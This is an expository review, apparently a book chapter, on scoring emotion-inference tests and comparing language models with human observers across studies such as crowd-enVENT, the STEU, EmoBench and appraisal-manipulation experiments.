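In some crowd-enVENT texts, all five readers agreed on an emotion, but the writer had felt a different one. One writer was proud of having organised an aunt's funeral, but the readers all chose sadness. Another was angry when her waters broke early, and the readers chose fear. A third, who had been asked for an event that caused no emotion, wrote about breaking up with a partner. Other mismatches hardly count as errors. One writer reported joy at finally mastering a song on the guitar and the readers chose pride, but the writer very likely felt both. The writers had no way to report a second emotion, so 50% probably understates how well the readers understood them.

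The mix of stories is also artificial. Every label had the same number of texts, except guilt and shame, which had half as many, so a break-up that leaves someone unmoved is probably more common in the test than in life. The texts are also short. Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings*, found that about 800 of the 1,200 had at most 100 characters. Human readers rated appraisals more accurately when texts were longer, up to about 400 or 500 characters.

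Readers' gender and experience made little difference. Pairs of women agreed on the emotion slightly more often than pairs of men (55% versus 49%). Readers who had been through something similar were, if anything, slightly worse at inferring the writer's appraisals, perhaps because they drew on their own experience instead of the text.

### Scoring emotion labels

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. It means little until one knows what guessing would score. A common correction is

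corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Ekman's Japanese observers, at 57% with two equally likely outcomes, get (.57 − .50) / .50 = .14. The crowd-enVENT readers had 13 options, so chance was about 8%, and their 50% becomes .46. The lower accuracy is the better performance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two people, has the same form but estimates chance from how often each of them uses each label.

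Accuracy can also hide what kind of mistake someone makes. Precision is the share of a person's "trust" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of all the trust stories that the person finds. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

The next table gives these scores for the majority answer of the five crowd-enVENT readers, marked against the writer's emotion.

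| Writer's emotion | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | .78 | .69 | .73 |
| Fear | .66 | .83 | .73 |
| Disgust | .85 | .53 | .65 |
| Relief | .56 | .74 | .64 |
| Sadness | .54 | .76 | .63 |
| Pride | .52 | .69 | .59 |
| Anger | .50 | .66 | .57 |
| Guilt | .48 | .58 | .53 |
| Trust | .95 | .36 | .52 |
| Joy | .41 | .62 | .49 |
| Shame | .48 | .48 | .48 |
| Surprise | .57 | .33 | .42 |
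| No emotion | .72 | .21 | .33 |

When readers chose trust, they were nearly always right, but they missed almost two thirds of the trust stories. They identified most of the joyful stories, but also chose joy for many others.

There are several ways to average F1, and they can give very different results. Suppose experiencers may report more than one emotion, and a model answers "sadness" to every story:

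| Story | Experiencer's emotions | Model's answer | F1 for the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sadness, anger | Sadness | .67 |
| B | Sadness | Sadness | 1 |
| C | Guilt | Sadness | 0 |

- Example F1 is the average over stories: (.67 + 1 + 0) / 3 = .56.
- Micro F1 pools all the answers before applying the formula. There are two hits, one false alarm and two misses, which gives 4 / 7 = .57.
- Macro F1 is computed for each emotion and then averaged. Sadness gets .80, anger 0 and guilt 0, so the average is .27.

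Only macro F1 makes it obvious that the model predicts the same emotion for every situation. Macro F1 gives rare and common emotions equal weight, while common emotions dominate micro F1.

The choice of F1 measure also affects scores on real answers. In *CAREBench*, a dataset of longer personal stories by Sun, Gross and colleagues (2026), experiencers and observers could both choose several emotions. The average human observer scored .62 on example F1, .53 on micro F1 and .47 on macro F1 when marked against the experiencers' reports of positive emotions. A model's score on one of these measures is therefore not comparable with a human score on another.

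### Scoring ratings and spreads

Appraisals are ratings, so an answer can be close without being exact. Root mean square error, or RMSE, measures the typical distance from the answer key. If Ruth rates three appraisals 5, 4 and 2 and a model gives 4 to all of them, the errors are 1, 0 and 2. Their squares average 1.67, and the square root of that, 1.29, is the RMSE. Because the errors are squared, one large error raises the RMSE more than several small errors that add up to the same amount.

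On the five-point scales of crowd-enVENT, the average RMSE was 1.57 between a reader's ratings and the writer's, and 1.48 between two readers' ratings. Using the majority rating of the five readers reduced the RMSE against the writer's ratings only to 1.46. Readers were best at judging how pleasant the event had been (1.10) and did fairly well on the writer's responsibility (1.32). They were worse at judging other people's responsibility (1.54), whether the writer had anticipated the consequences (1.61), and urgency (1.68).

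Troiano and colleagues conclude that readers can reconstruct appraisals, partly because writers and readers gave similar average ratings for each emotion. The figures for individual stories are less impressive. Someone who answered 3 every time would have an RMSE of 1.41 if writers' ratings were spread evenly over the five points, and 2 if they were all at the two ends of the scale. An RMSE therefore needs to be compared with the result of a simple strategy like this, as accuracy is compared with chance.

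Some papers divide RMSE by the range of the scale. Sun and colleagues report a normalised error of .389 for human observers' appraisal ratings. If they divided by 4, the range of a 1-to-5 scale, the original error was 1.56. That is almost exactly the crowd-enVENT figure, although their stories are nearly five times as long.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. It ranges from −1 (always in opposite directions) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfectly in step). If Ruth rates her control over three events as 1, 2 and 3 and a model rates it as 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but the RMSE is 2, because the model puts the events in the right order but overestimates her control by 2 points each time. Pearson's correlation uses the ratings themselves, while Spearman's uses only their order.

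Unlike these measures, Wasserstein distance compares one spread of answers with another. It is how far, on average, the answers in one spread have to move to match the other. Suppose half the observers rate Ruth's control at 1 and half at 5, while a model rates it 3 every time. The two averages are identical, but every answer has to move two points, so the distance is 2. If the model instead rated it 2 half the time and 4 the other half, the distance would be 1. Emotion words have no order, but one can still calculate the share of answers that would have to change.

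### How a model can beat the average person

Ruth's story also shows how a model can score "better than human" without understanding her better than the observers do. Of the observers, 60% chose sadness, and the other three emotions drew 20%, 15% and 5%. If the majority answer counts as correct, an observer picked at random is right 60% of the time, while a model that gives the observers' most common answer for every story of this kind scores 100%.

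A model that always answers "sadness" still has an advantage over the average observer when each answer is marked against that of another randomly chosen observer. Two people agree with probability .60² + .20² + .15² + .05² = .425, while the model agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. If the people who experience these situations feel sadness, anger, guilt and fear in the same proportions, marking against their own reports also gives 60% for the model and 42.5% for the average observer. The model is still wrong about every experiencer who felt something other than sadness, and 40% of its answers would have to change to match the spread of the observers' answers.

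The most common answer is the best single guess for someone who knows only the story, and it takes some knowledge of people to know which answer that is. Gandhi and colleagues report that models matched and sometimes exceeded the agreement between participants, which is an achievement. But we would expect the same result from a model that had learned the typical response and nothing about the people who respond differently.

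It is fairer to compare a model with a panel of readers than with a single reader, because a majority vote removes individual quirks from the human answers too. On crowd-enVENT, the average F1 between one reader and the writer was .49, and the majority vote of five readers reached .56. RoBERTa, a small language model that Troiano and colleagues trained on the writers' labels for 4,860 other texts, scored .59. That is ten points above the single reader but only three above the panel, and the readers had no such training. In *CAREBench*, the human score is the average of individual observers, so a model that exceeds it does better than a typical observer but may not do better than a panel.

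### Ways a test can mislead

A story may name the emotion that the reader is supposed to infer. If it says that Ruth "stood on the quay, furious", the test measures emotion recognition rather than inference. The crowd-enVENT corpus masks emotion words, their synonyms and misspellings, but the rest of the sentence can still reveal the missing word. One writer, sure of her husband's support, wrote that "i can … that no matter what he will be there". Little except "trust" fits the gap, and all five readers chose it. Rewriting the sentence is safer than blanking out a word. Researchers can also check how much the words around the gap reveal by showing people or a model only those words, without the event.

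A short list of options makes guessing easier and can make appraisals unnecessary. If the choices for Ruth are anger, joy, pride and relief, a reader only has to notice that something bad happened. The wrong options should include emotions that are just as unpleasant, such as guilt and sadness, and the chance level should appear beside the score. A list can also leave out the best answer. When Ruder and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model, the 13 crowd-enVENT labels, it gave answers outside the list 24 times, such as "embarrassment" and "disappointment". Letting people and models choose several emotions, or answer in their own words, avoids this but makes scoring harder.

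Published stories and their answers may end up in a model's training data. The crowd-enVENT texts and labels are public, so a high score on them could partly reflect memorization. The best protection is to use new stories that the researchers keep private until after the test. With older stories, researchers can change a detail that should change the emotion, such as who made Ruth late, and see whether the model still gives the published answer.

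Stories written by a model carry a different risk, because they may follow the most typical pattern for each emotion, which would be unusually easy for that model or another to recognise. Even light assistance from a model can alter a story. For *CAREBench*, a chatbot interviewed participants and assembled their replies into a narrative, which they then corrected. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the chatbot may have added details. Researchers can limit the problem by having people write some of the stories, reporting the results for those separately, and not testing a model on its own stories.

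The wording and order of the questions can also change the answers. GPT-4's appraisal ratings became less accurate when Ruder and colleagues added a question about the emotion to the prompt. People are open to similar effects. The crowd-enVENT readers named the emotion before they rated the appraisals, and the dataset's creators suspect that the opposite order might have produced different judgements. *Emotion-Aware, Emotion-Agnostic, or Automatic* (Hofmann, Troiano and Klinger, 2021) compared people who rated appraisals from the text alone with people who also knew the writer's emotion. Those who knew the emotion agreed with one another substantially more. They may have understood the event better, or they may have filled in the appraisals that usually go with the emotion. A careful test uses several wordings and orders, repeats each one, and reports how much the scores vary. It also gives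 people and models the same information and questions.

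## Do language models name the emotion that human observers name?

Gandhi and colleagues gave the same stories to 567 people and three language models, and the models chose the most common human answer about as often as a typical person did. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, all several generations behind the models of late 2026. The experiment is still worth examining closely because it measured forward and backward inference separately, and because its human participants often rejected the emotions the researchers had derived from appraisal theory.

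### From 20 stories to 1,280 questions

Each story follows a causal template, which is an outline of the chain from event to emotion with blanks for the details. In one story, a high school student called Amy is applying to college. A language model filled in two versions of three details:

| Detail | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| What Amy wants | To attend the local state college | To attend a private liberal arts college |
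| Her control | She thinks she can influence the decision | She thinks the decision is mostly random |
| The outcome | The state college accepts her and the private one rejects her | The private college accepts her and the state one rejects her |

These combine into eight scenarios. Rejection by the state college is bad news only if Amy wanted to go there, so goal congruence depends on both her wish and the outcome.

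A complete scenario has an outcome, two appraisals and an emotion. The researchers withheld each of these in turn and asked for it. In one question, for example, the reader learns that the state college has accepted Amy, that she thought she could influence the decision and that she is joyful. The reader then has to infer which college she wanted. Each story has eight scenarios with four questions each, or 32 questions. Ten stories vary goal congruence and control, and another ten vary safety and expectedness, for a total of 640 questions. Another 640 repeat these questions with a picture of the person's face.

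The language model that supplied the details never had to infer an emotion. The researchers assigned the emotions themselves, before asking anyone:

| Goal congruence and control | Theory label | Safety and expectedness | Theory label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted outcome, with control | Joyful | Safe and expected | Relieved |
| Unwanted outcome, with control | Frustrated | Unsafe and expected | Resigned |
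| Wanted outcome, without control | Grateful | Safe and unexpected | Surprised |
| Unwanted outcome, without control | Disappointed | Unsafe and unexpected | Devastated |

Questions about the emotion offered the four words from one set as options. All other questions had two options.

Because the stories were new, the models could not have memorised the answers. But the 1,280 questions cover only 20 stories, and 64 of the questions are about Amy and her two colleges. The 95% confidence interval around Claude's main score is 60% to 64%, and a different set of 20 stories could easily move the score outside that range.

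### How closely the models matched people

About 20 people answered each question. Gandhi and colleagues measured how far these people agreed by comparing each person's answer with the majority answer of the others. They compared each model's answer with the majority answer of all the participants. Guessing would score 25% on questions about the emotion and 50% on all other questions. The table gives the main results for the questions without faces.

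| What the reader had to infer | Agreement among people | Models' agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal and control stories** | | |
| Emotion | 64% | Claude 62% |
| Outcome | 92% | Claude 87%, GPT-4 81% |
| Goal congruence | 86% | GPT-4 89%, Claude 88% |
| Control | 73% | Claude 87% |
| **Safety and expectedness stories** | | |
| Outcome | 76% | GPT-4 90%, Claude 89% |
| Safety | 70% | Claude 61% |

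Claude scored 62% on naming the emotion, level with a single ordinary reader but well below the 100% it would have scored by always giving the majority answer. People agreed on the emotion more often in the safety and expectedness stories (69%), but the models generally did worse on those stories than on the other set.

The results varied by appraisal. Both people and models easily worked out what Amy had wanted. People found control harder to judge, probably because the only clue is a fine distinction between words, such as whether Amy is "grateful" or "joyful" about getting in. Claude matched the majority on control much more often than the average participant did. It did markedly worse than people on safety, and not much better than a coin toss.

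The paper's original abstract called the models "superhuman" in some conditions, meaning that they predicted the majority answer better than the average person did. The revised abstract does not use the word.

Chain-of-thought raised agreement with the majority by 6.9 percentage points on average. It helped a lot with inferring goals, where GPT-4 rose from 71% to 89%, Claude from 69% to 88% and Gemini from 74% to 80%. These questions require a short deduction. For example, if the state college has rejected Amy and she is disappointed, she must have wanted to go there. Writing down the rejection and the disappointment gives a model most of what it needs to infer the goal. In some other conditions, chain-of-thought did not have this effect.

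The faces were computer-generated, with an expression to match each theory label. Seeing one raised agreement on the emotion by 8.9 points, as one would expect when the face shows part of the answer. Faces also helped people infer the outcome in the safety and expectedness stories, where their agreement rose from 76% to 84%, still below GPT-4's 90%. But when Claude inferred the outcome in the goal and control stories, adding a face reduced its agreement with people from 87% to 73%. The models also became worse at inferring appraisals when they saw a face.

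Gandhi and colleagues asked each model every question 20 times, on a setting that lets its answers vary, and measured the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of its answers and that of people's answers. The models' answers were closer to people's than an even spread across the options would be. The models did best on outcomes, then on emotions, and were least consistent on appraisals.

An even spread is an easy baseline to beat, however, because a model can do so without reproducing any of the minority answers. Suppose 64% of people choose one emotion and 12% choose each of three others. To match their answers, we would have to change 39% of the answers in an even spread, but only 36% of the answers from a model that always gave the majority answer.

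### Why people disagreed with the theory labels

In the safety and expectedness stories, people agreed with one another about the emotion 69% of the time, but the theory labels matched their majority answers only 41% of the time. A model that gave the majority answer to all of these questions would have scored 41% against the theory labels, and a researcher would probably have concluded that it was bad at inferring emotions. For this reason, Gandhi and colleagues used the majority answers as their answer key.

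Some of the labels are questionable even by the standards of appraisal theory. For example, if Ruth expects a calm crossing to the island and has one, the table lists her emotion as relief, although she expected no threat to be relieved about. If she expects a dangerous crossing and the sea turns out to be calm, the table lists surprise, although the theory predicts relief.

The choice of words probably reduced agreement with the theory labels further. "Relieved" is the only clearly pleasant word in its set, and "devastated" is the most strongly unpleasant. If everyone chose "relieved" for all the safe outcomes and "devastated" for all the unsafe ones, they would agree with one another perfectly but match the theory labels exactly half the time. Real participants were less uniform, but the example shows that people can reject many of the labels while still paying close attention to an appraisal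 such as safety.

The stories may also have failed to convey the appraisals. The researchers wrote them so that readers had to judge from the context and the character's point of view whether an outcome was safe or expected. A reader who judged the danger differently would choose a different emotion, even while reasoning as the theory describes.

This may not count much against appraisal theory, since each label rests on only two appraisals. "Grateful", for example, does not fit if Amy thinks admissions are mostly random, because she then has nobody to thank. A defender of the theory can fairly blame the table. But Desmond Ong, who co-wrote the meta-analysis of appraisals and emotions, helped draw up that table. If he and his colleagues could not get reliable labels from two appraisals, other test designers should not assume that their own labels are right.

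Doubtful labels also affect the backward questions, which present the label as a fact about the character. A participant who reads that someone is "surprised" has to work out whether the outcome was safe, and surprise is poor evidence of that. This may be why people agreed on the outcome 92% of the time in the goal and control stories but only 76% of the time in the others. It also makes the models' lead in the second set less impressive, because they beat human agreement on outcomes only where the questions left people unsure.

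### A test with appraisal theory as its answer key

Psychologists argued over how to score tests of emotional intelligence, the ability to perceive, understand and manage emotions, long before they tested language models. Most tests counted an answer as right if enough people or experts gave it. MacCann objected in *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence* (2006) that this made the meaning of a score unclear, and based the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding (STEU) on Ira Roseman's appraisal theory instead. *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* (MacCann and Roberts, 2008) introduced the test to other researchers.

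The STEU used a later version of Roseman's theory, with seven appraisals instead of five. Mohoric's *Test of Understanding Emotions*, which describes another test built on the same model, lists them: unexpectedness, situational state, motivational state, probability, agency, control potential and problem type. Anyone who knows how a person appraises a situation in all seven ways should be able to predict the person's emotion.

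The STEU has 42 questions, each with five options. In 36 of them, the test-taker reads about a situation and chooses the most likely emotion. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The other six questions name an emotion, such as surprise, and ask which event probably caused it. Some of the situations are abstract, such as a person reaching a goal through their own actions. These questions practically state the appraisals, so the test-taker only has to know which emotion goes with them.

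Several questions offer both "sad" and "distressed" as answers. In Roseman's system, a person is sad when something pleasant is gone and distressed when something unpleasant is present. Few people distinguish the two words so strictly in conversation, and a test-taker who uses them loosely will lose marks.

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave the STEU and four other tests to six models in December 2024 and January 2025. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81% across the five tests, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies.

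Three of the five tests concern what to do about an emotion. Only the STEU and the Geneva Emotion Knowledge Test (GEMOK-Blends) require emotion inference. The GEMOK-Blends has 20 longer stories, each about a character with two emotions, and test-takers choose the pair of words that fits best. The stories also describe the character's behaviour and bodily reactions, so the test partly measures emotion recognition. For example, when Rachel's favourite band comes on stage, her heart beats faster and she wishes the moment would last forever.

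| | STEU | GEMOK-Blends |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 72% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 85% | 87% |
| Copilot 365 | 78% | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81% | 90% |
| Average of the six models | 78% | 85% |
| People in the original studies | 60% | 67% |

The human STEU score comes from 200 Australian undergraduates and does not seem unusually low, because 94 British and American adults averaged 63% on a 19-question version in a study by Schlegel and colleagues. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) also found that GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, beat the typical human score on the STEU.

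These results show that the models apply Roseman's theory to short situations more consistently than most people do, but not that the models answer as people do. When participants in the college study departed from the theory labels, Gandhi and colleagues treated the labels as doubtful, whereas people who depart from the STEU key, which follows Roseman's theory, lose marks. A model therefore has to disagree with most people to be marked correct on any STEU question where most people disagree with Roseman.

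There is some evidence that models and people find the same questions hard. Across all 105 questions, Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of .46 between the shares of people and of models that answered each question correctly. This also counts against the models having memorised the answers, a reasonable suspicion because the STEU questions have been public for years. Memorisation would make hard questions as easy as simple ones. The six models resembled one another far more than they resembled people. Their agreement with one another was .88, where 1 is perfect, so their results aren't six independent confirmations.

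A model's answer can be reasonable even when the key marks it wrong. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) reports that Dalal and colleagues asked people to rate the plausibility of STEU answers marked as errors, and some of those answers turned out to reflect reasonable appraisals. The paper also notes that the test embeds Western norms about expressing emotion.

Vocabulary may also partly explain the high scores. MacCann found that people with larger vocabularies did much better on the STEU, and Schlegel and colleagues found a correlation of .37 between vocabulary and scores on the short version. Language models have enormous vocabularies. *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), in which models rate the intensity of characters' emotions in 60 dialogues, has a similar problem. Its scores correlate so strongly with scores on general reasoning tests that Lubrano, Sayed and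 colleagues (2026), in *AttuneBench*, doubt whether it isolates emotional intelligence.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests, and take its success as further evidence that it has accurate knowledge of emotions. People found the new STEU questions about as difficult as the old ones, scoring 62% and 63%. But at least two of the new questions give away much of the answer. In one, Chris "felt a wave of contentment" as he looked at his artwork. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely people's answers to a test's questions are related, was also only .11 for the new version, compared with .41 for the original. Both figures are low, and .11 suggests that the new questions hardly measure a common ability.

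### Newer models and harder questions

STEU scores have continued to rise. Even GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, did much better than chance, although *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* found that its score depended on the prompt. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models and reported 91% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 85% for DeepSeek-R1. It left out nine questions whose answers might reasonably differ between social groups, which probably made the test easier. With 33 questions left, the gap between 91% and 85% is only two questions, so the STEU can no longer distinguish between the best models.

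In the same experiment, Fang and colleagues added a profile of the user to the prompt, as a chatbot with a memory might do. This should have made no difference, because the questions were still about other people, but it significantly changed the accuracy of 11 of the 15 models, nearly always for the worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell to 80% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and to 77% when the user was disadvantaged. One question is about Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is joy. In the researchers' illustration, a model answers "joy" without a profile, but with one it answers as if the user were Kevin, choosing "pride" for an advantaged user and "relief" for a disadvantaged one.

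Other tests have produced much lower scores. *EmoBench* (2024) consists of 400 handwritten questions in English and Chinese, according to the survey *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). Its questions on emotional understanding ask what someone feels and why. According to *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026), they involve ambiguous situations, subtle cues, personal beliefs and people who see the same event differently. Humans did substantially better than models on EmoBench. In *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models*, Herbert, Sun and colleagues contrast this result with the study by Schlegel and colleagues, in which models outperformed humans. The two studies tested different models, but they also used different questions. A STEU question describes a situation in a sentence or two, with little to distract from the appraisals,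 while the answer to an EmoBench question may depend on something that only one character believes.

Newer models still struggle with such questions. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models on 480 expert-written questions, each in English and Chinese. One task was to predict a person's emotion, and another was to recognise an emotion the person was hiding. The table shows results for five of the models.

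| | Predicting, English | Predicting, Chinese | Hidden, English | Hidden, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55% | 56% | 32% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 57% | 33% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 38% | 57% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 53% | 31% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 48% | 26% | 51% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored 85% on the shortened STEU and 32% on the English prediction questions here. Because the scores differ so much, either one alone is weak evidence of how well the model infers emotions in general.

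Some of the errors are also debatable. In one story, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" without explaining why, and the colleague asks whether the senior employee has any specific suggestions. Most models answered that the colleague felt "grievance", but the answer key lists "aversion/dissatisfaction". Lv and colleagues see a consistent tendency among the models to mistake restrained resistance for passive hurt. The two emotions do involve different appraisals, but many readers might think the colleague felt both. It is also unclear why GPT-5 scored 26 points lower on hidden emotions when the questions were in English. Either the model or the translation of the cues and emotion words could be responsible.

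Predicting what people say about their own feelings is harder still. For *AttuneBench*, Lubrano and colleagues had 11 people hold 200 conversations with chatbots and tag their own emotions as they went, using a list of 20 words. Eleven models, including the 2026 models Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then read the conversations and predicted the tags. F1 for exact matches was between .13 and .14 for ten of the models and .11 for the other. Partial credit for similar emotions raised the scores only to between .23 and .28.

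These very poor figures may partly reflect the optional tagging, since a model could lose marks for naming a feeling that the person had but did not record. The 20 words also include near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous". The strongest models did no better than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, which suggests that the conversation lacked much of the information they needed. Human observers might not have done much better.

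The most direct recent comparison between a model and human observers involves labelling texts rather than inferring emotions from situations. *Granularity paradox*, published in March 2026, measured agreement among five people and then added GPT-5 as a sixth annotator, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. With the short list of emotions used in the SemEval competitions, adding GPT-5 left agreement almost unchanged, at .458 instead of .462. With GoEmotions, a list of more than two dozen labels, agreement fell from .438 to .376. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other when the labels were broad, but less well when it had to choose between labels with similar meanings.

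## Do models' answers change as the theory predicts when a story's details are varied?

A model can name the right emotion for a story without using the detail that, according to appraisal theory, determines it. If most stories about missed ferries end in sadness, "sad" will usually be correct whether or not the model uses information about who was to blame. Controlled variation is a stricter test, in which researchers write two versions of a story that differ in only one appraisal and see how the model's answer changes.

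Suppose observers and three models rate Ruth's anger and guilt from 1 to 9, first when a storm cancels the ferry and then when the taxi driver makes her miss it. These ratings are invented:

| | Anger, storm | Anger, driver | Change in anger | Change in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observers | 2 | 7 | +5 | 0 |
| Model A | 6 | 7 | +1 | 0 |
| Model B | 2 | 7 | +5 | +4 |
| Model C | 4 | 9 | +5 | 0 |

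Model A's anger rating rises too little. Model B's rises by the right amount, but its guilt rating rises too, so it may be responding to something less specific than blame, such as the second story being more upsetting. Model C overestimates Ruth's anger in both versions but responds to the change exactly as the observers do. A test that used only the taxi story and asked only about anger would give A and B full marks and C a lower score.

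Appraisal theory predicts whether a rating should rise or fall when a detail changes, but not by how many points, so the size of a model's change has to be compared with the change in ratings from people who read the same two versions. Several of the studies below had no such ratings, or had ratings of slightly different material.

### Memories and coin flips

Tak and Gratch (2023), in *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for accuracy and for how their answers changed when a story's details were varied in a controlled way. In the first test, the models read 35 accounts of events from people's own lives, such as the death of a grandfather while the writer was abroad. For each account, they rated seven appraisals and listed up to four emotions that someone in the situation would probably feel.

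At least one of GPT-3.5's four words matched one of the writer's own for 80% of the stories, compared with 77% for GPT-4. The first word matched for 43% of the stories with GPT-3.5 and 37% with GPT-4. Tak and Gratch also placed the words on scales of pleasantness, arousal and dominance (how far a person feels in command of the situation). The models' words correlated closely with the writers' on pleasantness, at .79 for GPT-3.5 and .78 for GPT-4, but less closely on arousal, at .69 and .53, and only at .34 and .03 on dominance.

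*Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?* reports that the models' appraisal ratings also matched the writers' closely, but that the links between appraisals and emotions were different. Among the writers, the pleasantness of the emotion depended on goal congruence, as the theory predicts, while for GPT-3.5 it depended mainly on whether the person expected things to turn out as they wished. GPT-3.5 rated these two appraisals so similarly that the analysis could hardly separate them, but an experiment can vary them independently.

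No outside readers judged the 35 stories, so we can't tell how many of the mismatches a person would have avoided. In a follow-up, *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* (2024), the researchers acknowledge this problem and the small number of stories.

For the second study, Tak and Gratch used a game that researchers had already tested on people. Two players take turns flipping a coin, and the first to get four heads wins. They asked the model to imagine that it had lost, was two heads behind, was about to start, was two heads ahead or had won. The stakes were "a little bit", "a medium amount" or "a lot" of money. The model rated its hope, fear, joy and sadness from 1 to 100, as well as how important winning was, how likely it was and how much control it had. People had also answered as players, so the comparison tests how well the models reproduce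 people's reactions, not what they infer about a named character.

Each model answered each of the game's 15 versions about 100 times. The table shows how strongly each detail affected the answers, measured by partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in the answers that a detail explains once the effects of the other details are set aside.

| | GPT-3.5: stakes | GPT-3.5: state of the game | GPT-4: stakes | GPT-4: state of the game |
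|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | .00 | .61 | .19 | .85 |
| Fear | .08 | .63 | .75 | .57 |
| Joy | .01 | .87 | .05 | .96 |
| Sadness | .04 | .65 | .33 | .89 |
| Importance of winning | .05 | .14 | .99 | .04 |

The state of the game strongly affected both models' ratings of all four emotions. The stakes hardly affected GPT-3.5's ratings, although more money should make every feeling about the game stronger. The stakes did affect GPT-4's ratings, especially of fear, but neither model predicted the intensity of people's emotions well.

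The last row concerns coping, which is what people do to manage a stressful situation or their feelings about it. Players may care less about winning when they are behind and more when they are ahead. GPT-4's rating of the importance of winning depended almost entirely on the money and hardly at all on who was ahead. Neither model reproduced the growing engagement that people reported.

These effect sizes should be read with some caution. People who play the game differ from one another, which makes a small effect hard to see. One model answering the same question 100 times varies much less, so even a small shift can explain nearly all of the variation in its answers. The .99 for GPT-4 means that the stakes changed its answer very consistently, but the change could have been small.

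Some of the failures came from the prompt. The models gave wrong chances of winning for games that were already over, and they sometimes answered 50 or 0 to every emotion question. Tak and Gratch added a reminder that the game had ended and a request not to give noncommittal answers. GPT-4 then did much better on engagement and gave the better results of the two models. Stating the stakes as sums from $1 to $1,000,000 had made the answers almost random.

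Tak and Gratch also replaced the coins with the board game *Battleship*. Appraisal theory predicts that events people appraise in the same way will produce the same emotions, however different the events look. The emotions GPT-4 inferred still followed the state of the game, with effects between .85 and .90. But the effect of the stakes on fear fell from .69 with the improved coin prompt to .21, and on sadness from .41 to .01. This is evidence that GPT-4 responded to the surface of the story, but it is not conclusive, because *Battleship* involves some skill and a player could reasonably appraise it as more controllable than a coin.

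### Whose side is Robert on?

Goal congruence is the easiest appraisal to vary on its own, because a sports result that delights one fan will upset another. In *What's Next in Affective Modeling?*, Yongsatianchot, Thejll-Madsen and Marsella (2023) told GPT-4 about Robert, who is watching Team A play Team B. The match was either football or Quidditch, the flying game from the Harry Potter books.

In the forward questions, Robert supports Team A, and the model has to infer how he feels about what happens. GPT-4 answered all 14 football questions and all 10 Quidditch questions correctly. It answered that Robert would be happy when Team B scored an own goal, and impressed but disappointed or concerned when Team B scored with a bicycle kick.

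One pair of Quidditch questions differs only in a number. Catching the golden snitch ends the match and earns 150 points. If Team A catches it when 100 points behind, they win, and GPT-4 predicted that Robert would be excited and hopeful. If they catch it when 160 points behind, they still lose, and GPT-4 predicted that he would be disappointed. A model that only associated catching the snitch with joy would have given the same answer both times.

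In the backward questions, GPT-4 had to infer which team Robert supported from what had happened and how he felt. It answered all 22 football questions correctly but missed 8 of 30 about Quidditch. Four of the mistakes involved the same situation, in which a team caught the snitch while 160 points behind. When the researchers asked how much the snitch was worth, GPT-4 correctly replied 150, and it then corrected all of its answers. It could state the rule but had not applied it, which is a different failure from misjudging how fans feel.

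The researchers judged the answers themselves and accepted any plausible emotion. This makes the perfect forward scores less impressive, because several pleasant emotions would have counted as correct when Robert's team did well. Still, the results agree with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that models are good at working out what a person wants.

### Losing a friend or facing criticism

A story can show which team someone supports more easily than how much control they have. *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) used the Stress and Coping Process Questionnaire, which the psychologists Perrez and Reicherts developed for people. The questionnaire contains nine stories about a loss or failure and nine about "aversive" situations, such as criticism or an argument.

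Each story has three parts. In one loss story, a close friend moves far away, weeks pass without contact, and it becomes clear that the friendship is not what it was. In one aversive story, a colleague complains that the reader avoids difficult work, another hints that the reader lacks interest in the job, and the reader eventually persuades them otherwise. By design, a person has less control over the losses than over the aversive events, and the losses are less changeable, meaning less likely to improve by themselves.

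One hundred adults had appraised the stories as intended. They rated the aversive situations as more controllable and more changeable than the losses, and lowered both ratings from the first part to the second, as things got worse. The models were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003.

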